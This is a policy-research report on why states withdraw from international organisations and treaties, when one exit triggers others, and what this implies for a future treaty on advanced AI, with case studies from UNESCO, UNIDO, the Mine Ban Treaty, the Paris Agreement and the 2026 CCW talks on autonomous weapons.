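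Enforcing states should probably let a state that leaves rejoin later, since departures are often temporary. But the UNESCO case shows how long an absence can last. A state that spent twenty years outside an arms treaty would have ample time to build whatever the treaty prohibited, and under a treaty on advanced AI, even one year might be enough.

Threats to leave can also lead to reform. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, finds that the changes following threats and departures often strengthen the institution. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, however, write that exit alone rarely brings about deep change.

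### The states most likely to leave

The best-supported warning sign that a state will leave is a wide gap between its preferences and those of the other members. A state with unusual preferences has more to complain about and fewer allies who could help it change the rules from inside. Researchers usually estimate the gap from votes in the UN General Assembly, where nearly all countries take positions on the same resolutions.

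Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild measured the effect with an earlier version of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, which covered 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. They compared members that left with members that stayed in each year, adjusting for other differences. Their main model implies that each additional point of distance on the voting scale nearly triples a state's odds of leaving in a given year.

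Strict enforcement works best when nearly all members support it, but accused states without allies in the treaty also tend to leave. A state with many allies has more reason to stay, but those allies can weaken the penalties.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also conclude that states losing power relative to others are more likely to withdraw. A declining state expects its bargaining position to get worse, so it has reason to press its demands now, while a rising state can wait and negotiate from greater strength. The evidence for this is less consistent. When Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild tested yearly changes in military capabilities, the estimate was in the expected direction but too uncertain to rule out chance. If the theory is right, a country with a shrinking lead in AI might be quicker to threaten to leave an AI treaty than the rival catching up to it.

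A powerful state may still stay where it has special influence. In January 2026 the United States announced it would leave 66 international bodies, but it stayed in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see this as consistent with past behaviour.

States sometimes leave for domestic reasons. Politicians can win support from some voters by presenting withdrawal as a defence of the national interest. Governments may also leave to save money. Canada left three organisations, including the UN World Tourism Organization, after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. The other members could hardly have prevented these departures by giving way on policy.

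Democracies leave more often than autocracies. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that voters can punish an elected government for accepting unpopular international decisions, while autocrats face less of this risk. Their main estimate implies that the odds of withdrawal are about 3.3 times as high for the most democratic states as for the most autocratic. They found no clear effect from a change in a government's political orientation, such as from left to right.

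Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between nationalism and withdrawal, even though nationalist governments tend to resent outside constraints. Nationalist and populist governments are far more common than withdrawals, and many of them complain about international organisations without leaving. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild also found no significant effect of nationalism.

That evidence is not conclusive, because both pairs relied on a crude measure of whether any party in a country emphasises national or ethnic identity, and their tests stop in 2014. Choi (2022), by contrast, found that nationalism was an important driver of withdrawal. For now, nationalist speeches are weak evidence that a government will leave, though they may matter in a particular case.

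### Do states flee strict enforcement?

An organisation has authority when it can make and enforce decisions that bind its members. Many scholars expect organisations with authority to lose more members, because governments dislike giving up control. But governments may also value such an organisation more, and its staff may be better at settling complaints before they become serious.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal, and specifically that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement mechanisms. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), they acknowledge that the research is divided. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organisations with more authority, while Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship (*Review of International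 Organizations*, 2024). In *The tyranny of the majority?*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler report results that depend on the type of authority.

| Study | Organisations covered | Measure of authority | Link with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 534, from 1914 to 2022 | Several tests of institutional strength, including enforcement | None |
| Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild | 493, from 1945 to 2014 | Binding majority votes; an independent secretariat and its powers | More withdrawals |
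| Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler | Major organisations only | More detailed scores for voting and for independent bodies | More with majority voting, fewer with independent bodies |
| Dijkstra and Ghassim | Up to 534, from 1816 to 2014 | Three separate sets of authority data | None that was consistent |

Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for different powers. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild distinguish between "pooling", in which members give up the ability to block decisions, and "delegation", in which they hand tasks to independent officials. They counted an organisation as pooling authority if it took binding decisions by majority vote. Members of these organisations were more than twice as likely to withdraw as members of otherwise similar organisations without pooling.

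The researchers gave each organisation a delegation score from 0 to 6. An independent secretariat earned three points, and the powers to enforce rules, monitor members and settle disputes earned one point each. They report that withdrawal was almost four times as likely at the top of the scale as at the bottom, although the coefficient in their main model implies a multiple closer to 2.7. Either way, the risk remained small, with only about one withdrawal in the data for every 860 years of membership.

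When the two researchers tested the four components of delegation separately, the independent secretariat had a significant effect, but enforcement, monitoring and dispute settlement did not. The overall effect of delegation was no longer significant when they weighted the components equally, looked only at the Cold War, or used a more detailed dataset with fewer than half as many observations. In their other paper, delegation was associated with fewer withdrawals. They suggest that independent bodies tend to look for decisions that most members can accept, while a majority can outvote everyone else.

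The two sides largely agree on enforcement itself. Neither von Borzyskowski and Vabulas nor Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that formal enforcement powers drive states out. With so few withdrawals to study, they could have missed a modest effect, but a large one seems unlikely.

The evidence that majority voting drives states out is stronger, though not conclusive. Part of the association might come from the treaties' exit clauses, which make leaving easier. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans show that these clauses are more common in organisations that use majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. They argue that states afraid of being outvoted demand a right to leave before they agree to join. Dijkstra and Ghassim found that organisations with exit clauses lose members more often. But the effect of pooling remained when Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild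 adjusted for exit clauses in their 2021 paper.

The studies also count withdrawals differently. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild followed each member separately, so five departures from one organisation in a year counted as five events. Dijkstra and Ghassim recorded only whether any member had left an organisation that year, so the same five departures counted once. An organisation that lost many members together would affect the first study's results more than the second's. Dijkstra and Ghassim also think that studies of individual states may give too much weight to prominent countries and organisations, such as the United States and the EU.

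The effect of authority may also depend on the member. In the 2021 paper, pooling authority had its strongest effect on democracies whose preferences differed sharply from those of the other members. For autocracies, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A study that averages over all members could therefore find little effect, even if majority voting makes some of them more likely to leave.

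Dijkstra and Ghassim's most consistent finding was that organisations whose members had more diverse preferences suffered both more criticism and more withdrawals. They measured criticism using news reports of complaints by member governments about 30 organisations between 1985 and 2014. Apart from diverse preferences, different factors accompanied criticism and withdrawals, so criticism is a poor guide to which members will leave. For example, organisations with competitors in the same field and region received less criticism but did not lose more or fewer members.

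They also found fewer withdrawals where the founding treaty included a procedure for amending it. This fits the bargaining theory well, because a state that can change the rules from inside has less need to threaten to leave. Organisations whose treaties included such a procedure may have differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't prove that adding an amendment clause would keep members in.

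### Powers on paper and penalties in practice

All these studies measure an organisation's powers rather than its decisions to use them against a particular member. A government may happily belong to a treaty with severe penalties for years, then leave as soon as the other members try to use those penalties against it.

Strict enforcement appears to have driven states out of institutions before. African regional organisations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups. The three states then left the Economic Community of West African States and formed their own alliance, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret as an effort to save face. Several African governments also announced plans to leave the International Criminal Court when they came to see its prosecutor as unfair and intrusive, although only Burundi had left by 2017. In both cases, the governments objected to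 how an institution had used its powers. But the new military rulers in the Sahel might have left anyway, since their aims had moved far from those of their neighbours.

Comparing firm stands with departures would not show whether strict enforcement drives states out, because governments choose when to stand firm. Suppose that 60 of 100 accused states would back down under pressure and the other 40 would leave. If the enforcing states could tell them apart and pressed only the 60, no state would leave after a firm stand. A researcher might then conclude that firm stands don't drive states out, even though they would have driven out the other 40.

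The record of suspensions suggests that something like this selection occurs. In Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that members are less likely to suspend a state that has a strong economy, plentiful oil or an alliance with a regional power. These are often the states whose departure would hurt the others most. The penalties that organisations impose may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if they penalised a great power.

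States also choose which organisations to join, as Downs and colleagues noted of treaties, so the members of a strict organisation may be unusually willing to comply. That could hide any tendency of strict rules to drive states away.

Applying these findings to arms control requires extrapolation, because the datasets leave out treaties without a permanent headquarters, such as the New START nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia. They would also exclude North Korea's announced withdrawal from the NPT, because that treaty has no secretariat of its own. An AI treaty with a permanent inspectorate would resemble the organisations in the data more closely than one that relied on periodic conferences.

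Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's estimates imply that the odds of withdrawal are about two and a half times as high in economic organisations as in security organisations. The researchers had expected states to be more reluctant to leave institutions that affect their survival. Such reluctance could help hold an AI treaty together, but the same concern for survival could make a state leave quickly if it believed a rival was cheating.

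Recent events may also depart from the historical pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count six formal intergovernmental organisations among the 66 bodies that the United States said it would leave in 2026. The United States had previously withdrawn from 18 such organisations, and never from more than two in a year.

The table lists signs that a threat to leave may be serious. None is reliable alone, and several are based on a few cases or on reasoning from the bargaining theory.

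| Warning sign | Why it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The state's preferences are far from those of the other members | It has more complaints and fewer allies | Strong for organisations; untested for arms treaties |
| The others have repeatedly rejected its proposals | It has little left to try from inside | Moderate; fits the bargaining theory and Britain's exit from UNESCO |
| It is a democracy that the majority keeps outvoting | Its voters may punish it for accepting the decisions | Moderate; researchers disagree about majority voting |
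| Its relative power is falling | It expects worse terms if it waits | Mixed |
| It would give up little influence by leaving | It has no veto or large voting share to protect | Suggestive; based mainly on American behaviour |
| It has given formal notice | It has moved beyond speeches and set a date | Suggestive; the United States cancelled its notice to the postal union |
| The others have already suspended it | It has fewer benefits to lose and may want to save face | Suggestive; three Sahel states left, but most suspended states return |

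## How one departure leads to others, and when it does not

When a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members have to decide whether it still serves them. If each departure removes the next state's reason to stay, the result is a cascade, which can empty a treaty even if only one member initially wanted to leave. Researchers have found few cascades in the historical record, though they are easy to construct in theory. Some clusters of departures that look like cascades had other causes.

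### Why a chain of departures runs or stops

The usual model of such chains comes from sociology. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) studies choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs.

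Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

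Granovetter's model applies equally well to leaving. He adapted it from Thomas Schelling's work on when residents move out of a neighbourhood, and gives the example of an audience that stays at a boring lecture because too few people have walked out yet.

Suppose a treaty has ten parties, and Party A leaves, perhaps because the others penalised it for a violation. Each of the other nine will stay only while the treaty has at least a certain number of members. The table shows two versions of the treaty, which differ only in Party C's minimum.

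| Party | First treaty: members needed | Result | Second treaty: members needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Leaves first | – | Leaves first |
| B | 10 | Leaves | 10 | Leaves |
| C | 9 | Leaves | 7 | Stays |
| D | 8 | Leaves | 8 | Stays |
| E | 7 | Leaves | 7 | Stays |
| F | 6 | Leaves | 6 | Stays |
| G | 5 | Leaves | 5 | Stays |
| H | 4 | Leaves | 4 | Stays |
| I | 3 | Leaves | 3 | Stays |
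| J | 2 | Leaves | 2 | Stays |

In the first treaty, A's departure leaves nine members. B will stay only if there are at least ten, so it leaves too, and the remaining eight are too few for C. Each departure then triggers the next until nobody is left. In the second treaty, A and B leave as before, but C needs only seven members and stays. D still has the eight it needs, so the chain stops.

Each of the nine parties that might follow A stays only if the treaty has enough members. That threshold averages six members in the first treaty and about 5.8 in the second. A diplomat assessing the members' overall commitment would hardly notice the difference, yet one treaty collapses and the other keeps eight of its ten parties. The outcome depends on how the thresholds are spread, because a single gap between them can stop the chain of departures.

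The second treaty could still collapse, however. If F now left for unrelated reasons, seven members would remain, and D, which needs eight, would follow. C and E, which need seven, would leave next, and then the others one by one. If D left instead of F, the remaining seven would all stay. The enforcing states would therefore need to know which members are close to their limits, as well as how many have left.

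A treaty can also lose half its members and then stabilise. Suppose five of the ten parties will stay as long as the treaty has at least five members. A and the four parties that require the most members may all leave, but the other five will stay. This does not mean that a treaty among those five would still achieve anything.

Granovetter expresses the process as *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has acted by time *t* and *F*[*r*(*t*)] is the share whose thresholds are at or below *r*(*t*). The chain stops when *r*(*t* + 1) equals *r*(*t*), because everyone who would act at that level has already done so.

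The model takes thresholds as given, but in practice nobody knows them, since governments may exaggerate or hide how close they are to leaving. Counting departures also suits arms control poorly, because a state might tolerate the loss of thirty distant members but leave at once if a hostile neighbour did. Departures from an arms treaty would then spread from rival to rival and stop at a state whose main rivals were still members.

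States may also leave because they expect others to. In the second treaty, D may give notice first if it believes that F is about to leave. A rumour alone could then start a chain of departures.

### The forecast that the Paris Agreement would collapse

*The Coming Collapse of the Paris Climate Agreement* (Druzin, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to the 2015 treaty, under which nearly every country sets a target for its own greenhouse gas emissions. President Trump had just announced that the United States would leave, and Druzin expected the agreement to unravel.

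Druzin's argument starts from network effects, where something becomes more valuable as more people use it, as a language does. A promise to cut emissions achieves little if two states make it and a great deal if 195 do. Each government therefore bases its choice on how many others it expects to take part. If governments become less confident that others will take part, some leave, which lowers confidence further. Druzin calls this a "negative bandwagon" and describes treaties that are prone to it as "tippy".

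Treaties differ in how easily one departure leads to others. A trade agreement keeps much of its value for the remaining members even after several have left. Agreements on labour standards are more fragile, because a country that abandons the standards can undercut those that keep them. Druzin considers environmental agreements the most fragile. They impose costs now to avoid damage later, and a country that leaves still benefits from everyone else's cuts.

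Druzin's main precedent is the Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty. The United States never ratified it, and more than 100 countries, including China and India, had no obligation to cut emissions. Canada withdrew in 2011, mainly citing the absence of the United States and China.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026. Despite predictions of an exodus, no other country had left by then. The remaining parties even deepened the agreement's provisions after the first withdrawal, according to *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021).

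One likely reason is that Druzin's argument concerns the value of the agreement as a whole, whereas a government decides whether to leave by weighing what it would gain and lose itself. An American exit makes the agreement less effective for everyone. But a country that chooses its own non-binding target gains little by leaving, however ineffective the agreement has become, and would attract criticism for doing so. Druzin thought the lack of a compliance mechanism made collapse more likely, but it may have encouraged countries to stay by making membership less demanding.

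Druzin did qualify the forecast, writing that governments might hold firm if they expected the United States to return after the next election, which it did. The essay also allowed that the agreement might "sputter along" in a weakened form without fully collapsing. Counting members cannot test that milder prediction, because a state can remain a party while doing less than it promised.

The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement is a harder test, since it showed that American membership could end again after any election. Other governments had a year's warning, but withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so a state that gave notice only after the United States had left would still be a member in December 2026.

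The Paris Agreement is therefore only limited evidence that a treaty with demanding obligations would survive a departure. A binding cap on AI training would require its parties to give up something they valued, and some might accept it only while their main competitors did too. It would probably take far fewer departures to make them leave than to make governments abandon a treaty that lets them set their own climate targets.

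### How often one departure leads to another

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas seem to have given two different answers on whether one withdrawal leads to others. In 2019 they named contagion as one of the main factors behind withdrawals from international organisations, a result they repeat in their 2024 article. In their 2026 policy brief, however, they write that the vast majority of withdrawals are one-offs.

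One member's departure can greatly raise the chance that others will leave, yet that chance can remain low. At the average rate of one withdrawal for every 860 years of membership, an organisation with 50 members would lose one about every 17 years. If one member's exit made each of the others five times as likely to leave, that would be strong contagion, but the chance of a second departure within a year would still be only about one in four.

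The 2026 brief also makes an exception for economically or politically powerful states, whose exit makes others more likely to follow. Its main example is the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries. After Britain withdrew in 2012, eight other members left, beginning with Lithuania that year and ending with Slovakia in 2017. The rest were Belgium, Denmark, France, Greece, New Zealand and Portugal.

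Nine members, including Britain, left UNIDO in what looks like a cascade, but the order of their departures does not prove that one caused the next. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that several members may have shared the same complaint. If so, persuading Britain to stay might not have kept the other eight. Because the departures were spread over five years, the remaining members would have had time to respond.

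The International Whaling Commission shows how one decision can lead several states to leave or threaten to leave. Changes to whaling quotas in 1959 led Britain, Japan and the Netherlands to threaten withdrawal. The commission then adjusted its policy, and Britain and Japan withdrew their threats. The Netherlands left anyway but came back three years later. In 1982 the members agreed on a moratorium on commercial whaling, and Canada left that year. Iceland left in 1992 and returned in 2002, and Japan announced its departure in 2018 after years of failed negotiations. These governments were reacting to the majority's decisions rather than following a leader.

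An enforcement dispute could produce the same pattern. If the parties to a treaty imposed a penalty that several members thought illegitimate, those members might all leave within a year or two. An observer could easily conclude that they were following the accused state's example, when they were leaving because of the penalty itself. Punishing the first state to leave might discourage imitators, but it would not address a grievance that the others already had, and could make it worse.

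Other clusters coincided with upheavals in world politics. Withdrawals peaked between 1935 and 1940, when the Axis powers and several other states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. They peaked again between 1949 and 1952, when the Soviet Union and seven other Eastern European states quit global bodies such as the World Health Organization and formed their own regional ones.

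Exits from treaties appear to cluster more than exits from organisations. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 572 unilateral exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. Only 222 were initial exits, which implies that about 350 were exits from a treaty that another state had already quit. This fits Helfer's finding that a small number of treaties account for most withdrawals. Contagion could explain the pattern, but so could the simpler possibility that some treaties suited many of their members badly.

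A departure can also discourage others if governments and voters elsewhere see that it harmed the state that left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that support for European integration rose in the remaining EU countries after Britain's referendum and its long, difficult departure. The EU had refused to accommodate Britain partly to deter other members from leaving. But the deterrent worked because Britain suffered visible economic losses. If a state left an arms treaty and quickly gained a military advantage, leaving would look more attractive to others.

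### The Mine Ban Treaty

Five European states have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 together. The treaty, also known as the Ottawa Convention, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel landmines. It had 165 parties shortly before the departures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had formally submitted their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty by 1 July 2025, when Human Rights Watch published *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*. Their withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, after the treaty's six-month notice period. The mine-clearance charity MAG gave 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland and 20 February for Poland. The five departures reduced the membership to about 160. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes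 them as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five countries border Russia, and they gave its full-scale invasion of Ukraine as the reason for their decisions. They had joined the treaty when the threat seemed smaller. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) records that Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded in the next two years, and Finland ratified it in 2012. Russia, China and the United States have never been parties.

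The five states left because they wanted a weapon that Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, already had and was using extensively in Ukraine. Their withdrawals did not come from an enforcement dispute, since Russia had never joined the treaty and the members therefore had no violator to punish or accommodate. Doubts about American protection may have contributed, because the United States had recently suggested that it might attach conditions to its NATO defence commitments.

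The timing also suggests a shared cause. Finland's defence minister said in December 2024 that the country was considering withdrawal, months before Poland and the Baltic states announced their decision. Imitation could still have played some part, because each government may have found it easier to abandon a humanitarian treaty when others were leaving too. But Finland and Poland would have faced the same threat even if Estonia had stayed.

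In terms of the threshold model, the invasion changed how the five states valued the treaty, but their departure did not lead members elsewhere to leave. A country with no hostile neighbour loses little by giving up landmines, and the departure of five distant members hardly changes that. The remaining parties responded mildly. Their annual meeting in Geneva ended on 5 December 2025 with expressions of "regret", according to a report republished by TRANSCEND Media Service (2025).

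One of the treaty's rules may have encouraged early departures. A state involved in an armed conflict cannot complete its withdrawal, so a government that fears invasion has to leave while it is still at peace. The rule is meant to keep the ban in force during wars, when it matters most, but it also gives threatened members a reason to leave before they are certain they need the weapon.

A state that leaves one treaty may leave related ones for the same reason. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland was also considering leaving the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that clusters of exits are more likely to involve one state leaving several treaties in this way than many states leaving one organisation.

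### Whether departures kill an institution

An institution can survive losing members. The most direct research on this went through two versions, which disagree on an important point. The first, a working paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas titled *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, covered 532 organisations between 1815 and 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, but not if it merged or had a successor.

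The two researchers used hazard models, which estimate how an event changes the chance that an existing organisation will cease to exist in a given year. In the working paper, the departure of a single member made no clear difference, but the risk of an organisation ceasing to exist was about three times as high when a third of the members left as when none or very few did. In the 2024 article, the effect of multiple departures was no longer statistically significant.

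| Question | Working paper | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| How many withdrawals preceded an organisation's death? | 16 per cent, or about one in six | 13 per cent |
| Does one member's exit raise the risk? | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Do several exits raise the risk? | Yes | No clear effect |
| What follows a powerful member's exit? | Lower risk (regional hegemons) | Lower risk (large economies) |
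| What follows a founding member's exit? | Not tested | Risk about five times as high |

The change is probably due largely to the article's exclusion of two small organisations. If one member leaves an organisation of three, the organisation dies by definition, so such a case is not evidence about whether exits cause collapse. One of the two was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that lost three-quarters of its members in 1979 and was the most extreme case in the working paper's data. The article also used withdrawals announced in the previous year, so that a departure would come before the death it might explain.

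The newer result's central estimate is still that the risk of death doubles when a third of the members leave. But large departures are so rare that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the normal risk to eleven times that risk. The data therefore can't establish whether mass departures are harmless.

Some organisations have survived heavy losses. The International Labour Organization lost 12 members around the two world wars. Four countries, 63 per cent of the membership, left the Central European Free Trade Agreement in 2004 to join the EU, and six others later joined the agreement. In theory, a smaller group may cooperate more easily, because fewer governments have to agree and those that leave are often the ones that disagreed with the rest.

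For comparison with the figure of one in six, about a quarter of all the organisations in the study died at some point, and only 7 per cent of those deaths followed a member's withdrawal.

Which state leaves seems to matter more than how many leave. Founding members negotiate the original rules, so other governments may treat their exit as a sign that the organisation has lost its purpose. Mauritania, Cameroon, Chad and Madagascar helped found an organisation of former French colonies, and all four had left by 1974. The members disagreed about its aims and its relations with France, and it ceased to exist in 1985.

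In that case, the same disagreements seem to have caused both the departures and the collapse. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge that a founder's exit may be a symptom of decline. The statistical result is also fragile. The data contain 74 withdrawals by founding members, and about 0.7 per cent of organisations die each year, so even a fivefold increase in risk would mean only two or three deaths in the year after those withdrawals.

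The article's data support the claim that organisations usually outlast the exit of a powerful member, since only five of the 51 that went through one eventually died. The article also reports that withdrawal by a large economy goes with a dramatically lower risk of death, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The estimate is so extreme that almost certainly no organisation died in the year after such an exit. But there were only about 100 of these withdrawals, and at the normal death rate one would expect fewer than one death in the year after them, so finding none is unremarkable.

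Case studies suggest how organisations survive a member's departure. When the United States left UNIDO in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, so it cut staff and restructured. The United States did not return, but the reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. However, Britain and Denmark were among the states that left in the 2010s.

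But almost half of the withdrawals by large economies ended with the state rejoining, sometimes after the organisation had reformed and sometimes after the state's own politics had changed. South Africa left several organisations under apartheid and returned in the 1990s, although they had not reformed to suit it. Exits without a return were associated with a higher risk of organisational death, though only at the edge of statistical significance.

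An organisation is in more danger if the departing member controls what the organisation exists to manage. The International Bauxite Association represented countries that mined the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which produced about 30 per cent of the world's supply, announced its departure in 1991, and the association dissolved before the end of the decade. An AI treaty that lost a leading chip producer or AI developer would be in a similar position. The United States and China would probably be founding members, so the finding about founders would also apply to them.

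### When a leading power withdraws

Heinkelmann-Wild studied 115 American withdrawals from treaties and organisations between 1945 and 2020, including cases where the United States remained a formal member but cut off all funding, or signed an agreement and then abandoned it. Survival alone did not count as resilience, because an organisation can hold meetings for years after it has stopped being useful. An institution counted as resilient only if its membership, its members' commitment and its regular activities all held steady or increased over the following decade, and as decaying if any of them declined.

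About 65 per cent of the institutions were resilient. The share was 80 per cent for formal organisations but only 55 per cent for agreements. The lower figure is more relevant to arms control treaties because they often have no organisation of their own.

Heinkelmann-Wild found four conditions that affected an institution's resilience. Institutions did better when more of the other major powers were members, because those powers could replace American money and leadership. Each additional power raised the probability of resilience by about 2.5 percentage points. Precise rules, a large secretariat and powers to monitor and enforce also helped, as did a connection to human rights. The probability fell by about 29 points if American participation was essential to solving the problem or if the United States actively undermined the institution from outside.

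The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lost its effect after the United States withdrew, even though no other member left. The United States put pressure on the remaining participants, and Iran stopped complying. Those participants included several major powers, but they could not save the agreement. The American exit had removed much of what Iran was receiving in return for its restraint, which a count of the remaining members would not have shown.

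These results come from a single country at a time when it was the world's strongest power. They may not apply to a treaty between two rivals of similar strength, where the remaining leader might not want to keep restraining itself. If one AI power left and began to race, the other could hardly take over as leader while still observing the limits.

### What leaving does to later cooperation

Withdrawal also affects the departing state's relations with the treaty's remaining members. Schmidt compared how often members and non-members ratified agreements with a state before and after it left a treaty. Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state, while non-members showed no similar change.

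Withdrawals are public, so if leaving simply gave a state a reputation for unreliability, both groups should have become more cautious. Schmidt concludes that direct experience matters more than reputation. The other members lose the benefits of the departing state's cooperation and resent its decision to abandon a shared commitment.

The effect was larger when an exit attracted more public attention. Withdrawals from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, probably because they harm the remaining members most directly. When France left an agreement on the status of NATO forces in 1966, its allies reacted angrily and tried to punish it, even though they had known of its intentions.

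A loss of about 8 per cent is unlikely to stop a government that believes its security is at stake. But the loss affects relations with the countries whose consent that government would need for a replacement treaty. This weakens a common argument for quitting an arms agreement, that the parties can negotiate a better one afterwards.

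## How consensus and voting rules shape a split

Most states that lose an argument inside a treaty stay in it. The decision rule largely determines what they lose, because the same disagreement can lead to a text with no substance under consensus but a penalty under voting.

Suppose nine parties are choosing a text whose strength can range from 0 (no text at all) to 10 (a strict ban). The highest strengths they would accept are 1, 2, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10. Under consensus, nothing stronger than 1 can pass. If a two-thirds majority is enough, six of the nine can adopt a text of strength 7, and the other three must accept it or leave.

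Consensus produces a weak text only if the majority will settle for one. If the six stronger supporters think any text below 3 is worse than none, perhaps because it would let governments pretend to have solved the problem, no text can pass.

Consensus also favours whichever side is content with the status quo, such as a state that opposes new rules. In an enforcement dispute, that side is the accused state, which can carry on as before for as long as the others fail to agree.

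### Autonomous weapons in Geneva, November 2026

States have come closest to testing these rules on AI at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiaries and blinding lasers through five separate protocols. The conference had to decide whether to start negotiating a sixth, on weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

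The CCW has no protocol on autonomous weapons that a state could be accused of breaking, so the dispute was over making rules rather than enforcing them. The conference is still useful evidence of what a determined minority can do with a veto, and that minority included two states that any treaty on advanced AI would need.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which support a treaty, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador chairing one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold's newsletter, the most detailed public account of the talks, comes from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

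The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as Russia and the United States did (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. A veto by one or two states can spare others from opposing a popular proposal in public.

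There were still many supporters. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the conference. JURIST describes the count as covering states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 were parties to the CCW and had voted for a mandate, they would have made up 77 per cent of the membership, well over two-thirds. Some would probably have hesitated to vote against the United States and Russia, but a voting rule would at least have forced them to choose.

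#### The blocked agenda

The trouble began over procedure, before any discussion of weapons. In the week before the conference, two annual meetings under existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had refused to consent unless the other parties restricted when observer organisations could speak. It wanted observers limited to "non-politicised" statements in a single slot at the end of the day, with an assurance that the whole slot would end if any party complained of a breach.

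Russia was targeting the European Union, which had observed CCW meetings since 1995 and often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to them, so Russia and the United States, the two main opponents of a treaty, did not always act as a bloc.

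On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference itself, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported from the opening session. To get round the objection, the talks went ahead informally and in private, without the observers.

This part of the conference did involve a kind of enforcement, because the EU was using a disarmament meeting to publicly blame Russia for a war. Because decisions required consensus, Russia could hold up the meeting's business until the others agreed to limit their criticism. A state accused of violating an AI treaty could use the same tactic against any agenda that included its own case.

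Many multilateral bodies settle procedural disputes by majority vote even if they require consensus on substance, but the CCW does not. In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus there has changed "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". A state can then extract concessions on one subject by withholding agreement on another.

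#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The mandate lost most of its content between Thursday evening and early Saturday morning. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the successive drafts:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The key words are all in dispute: "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
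| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
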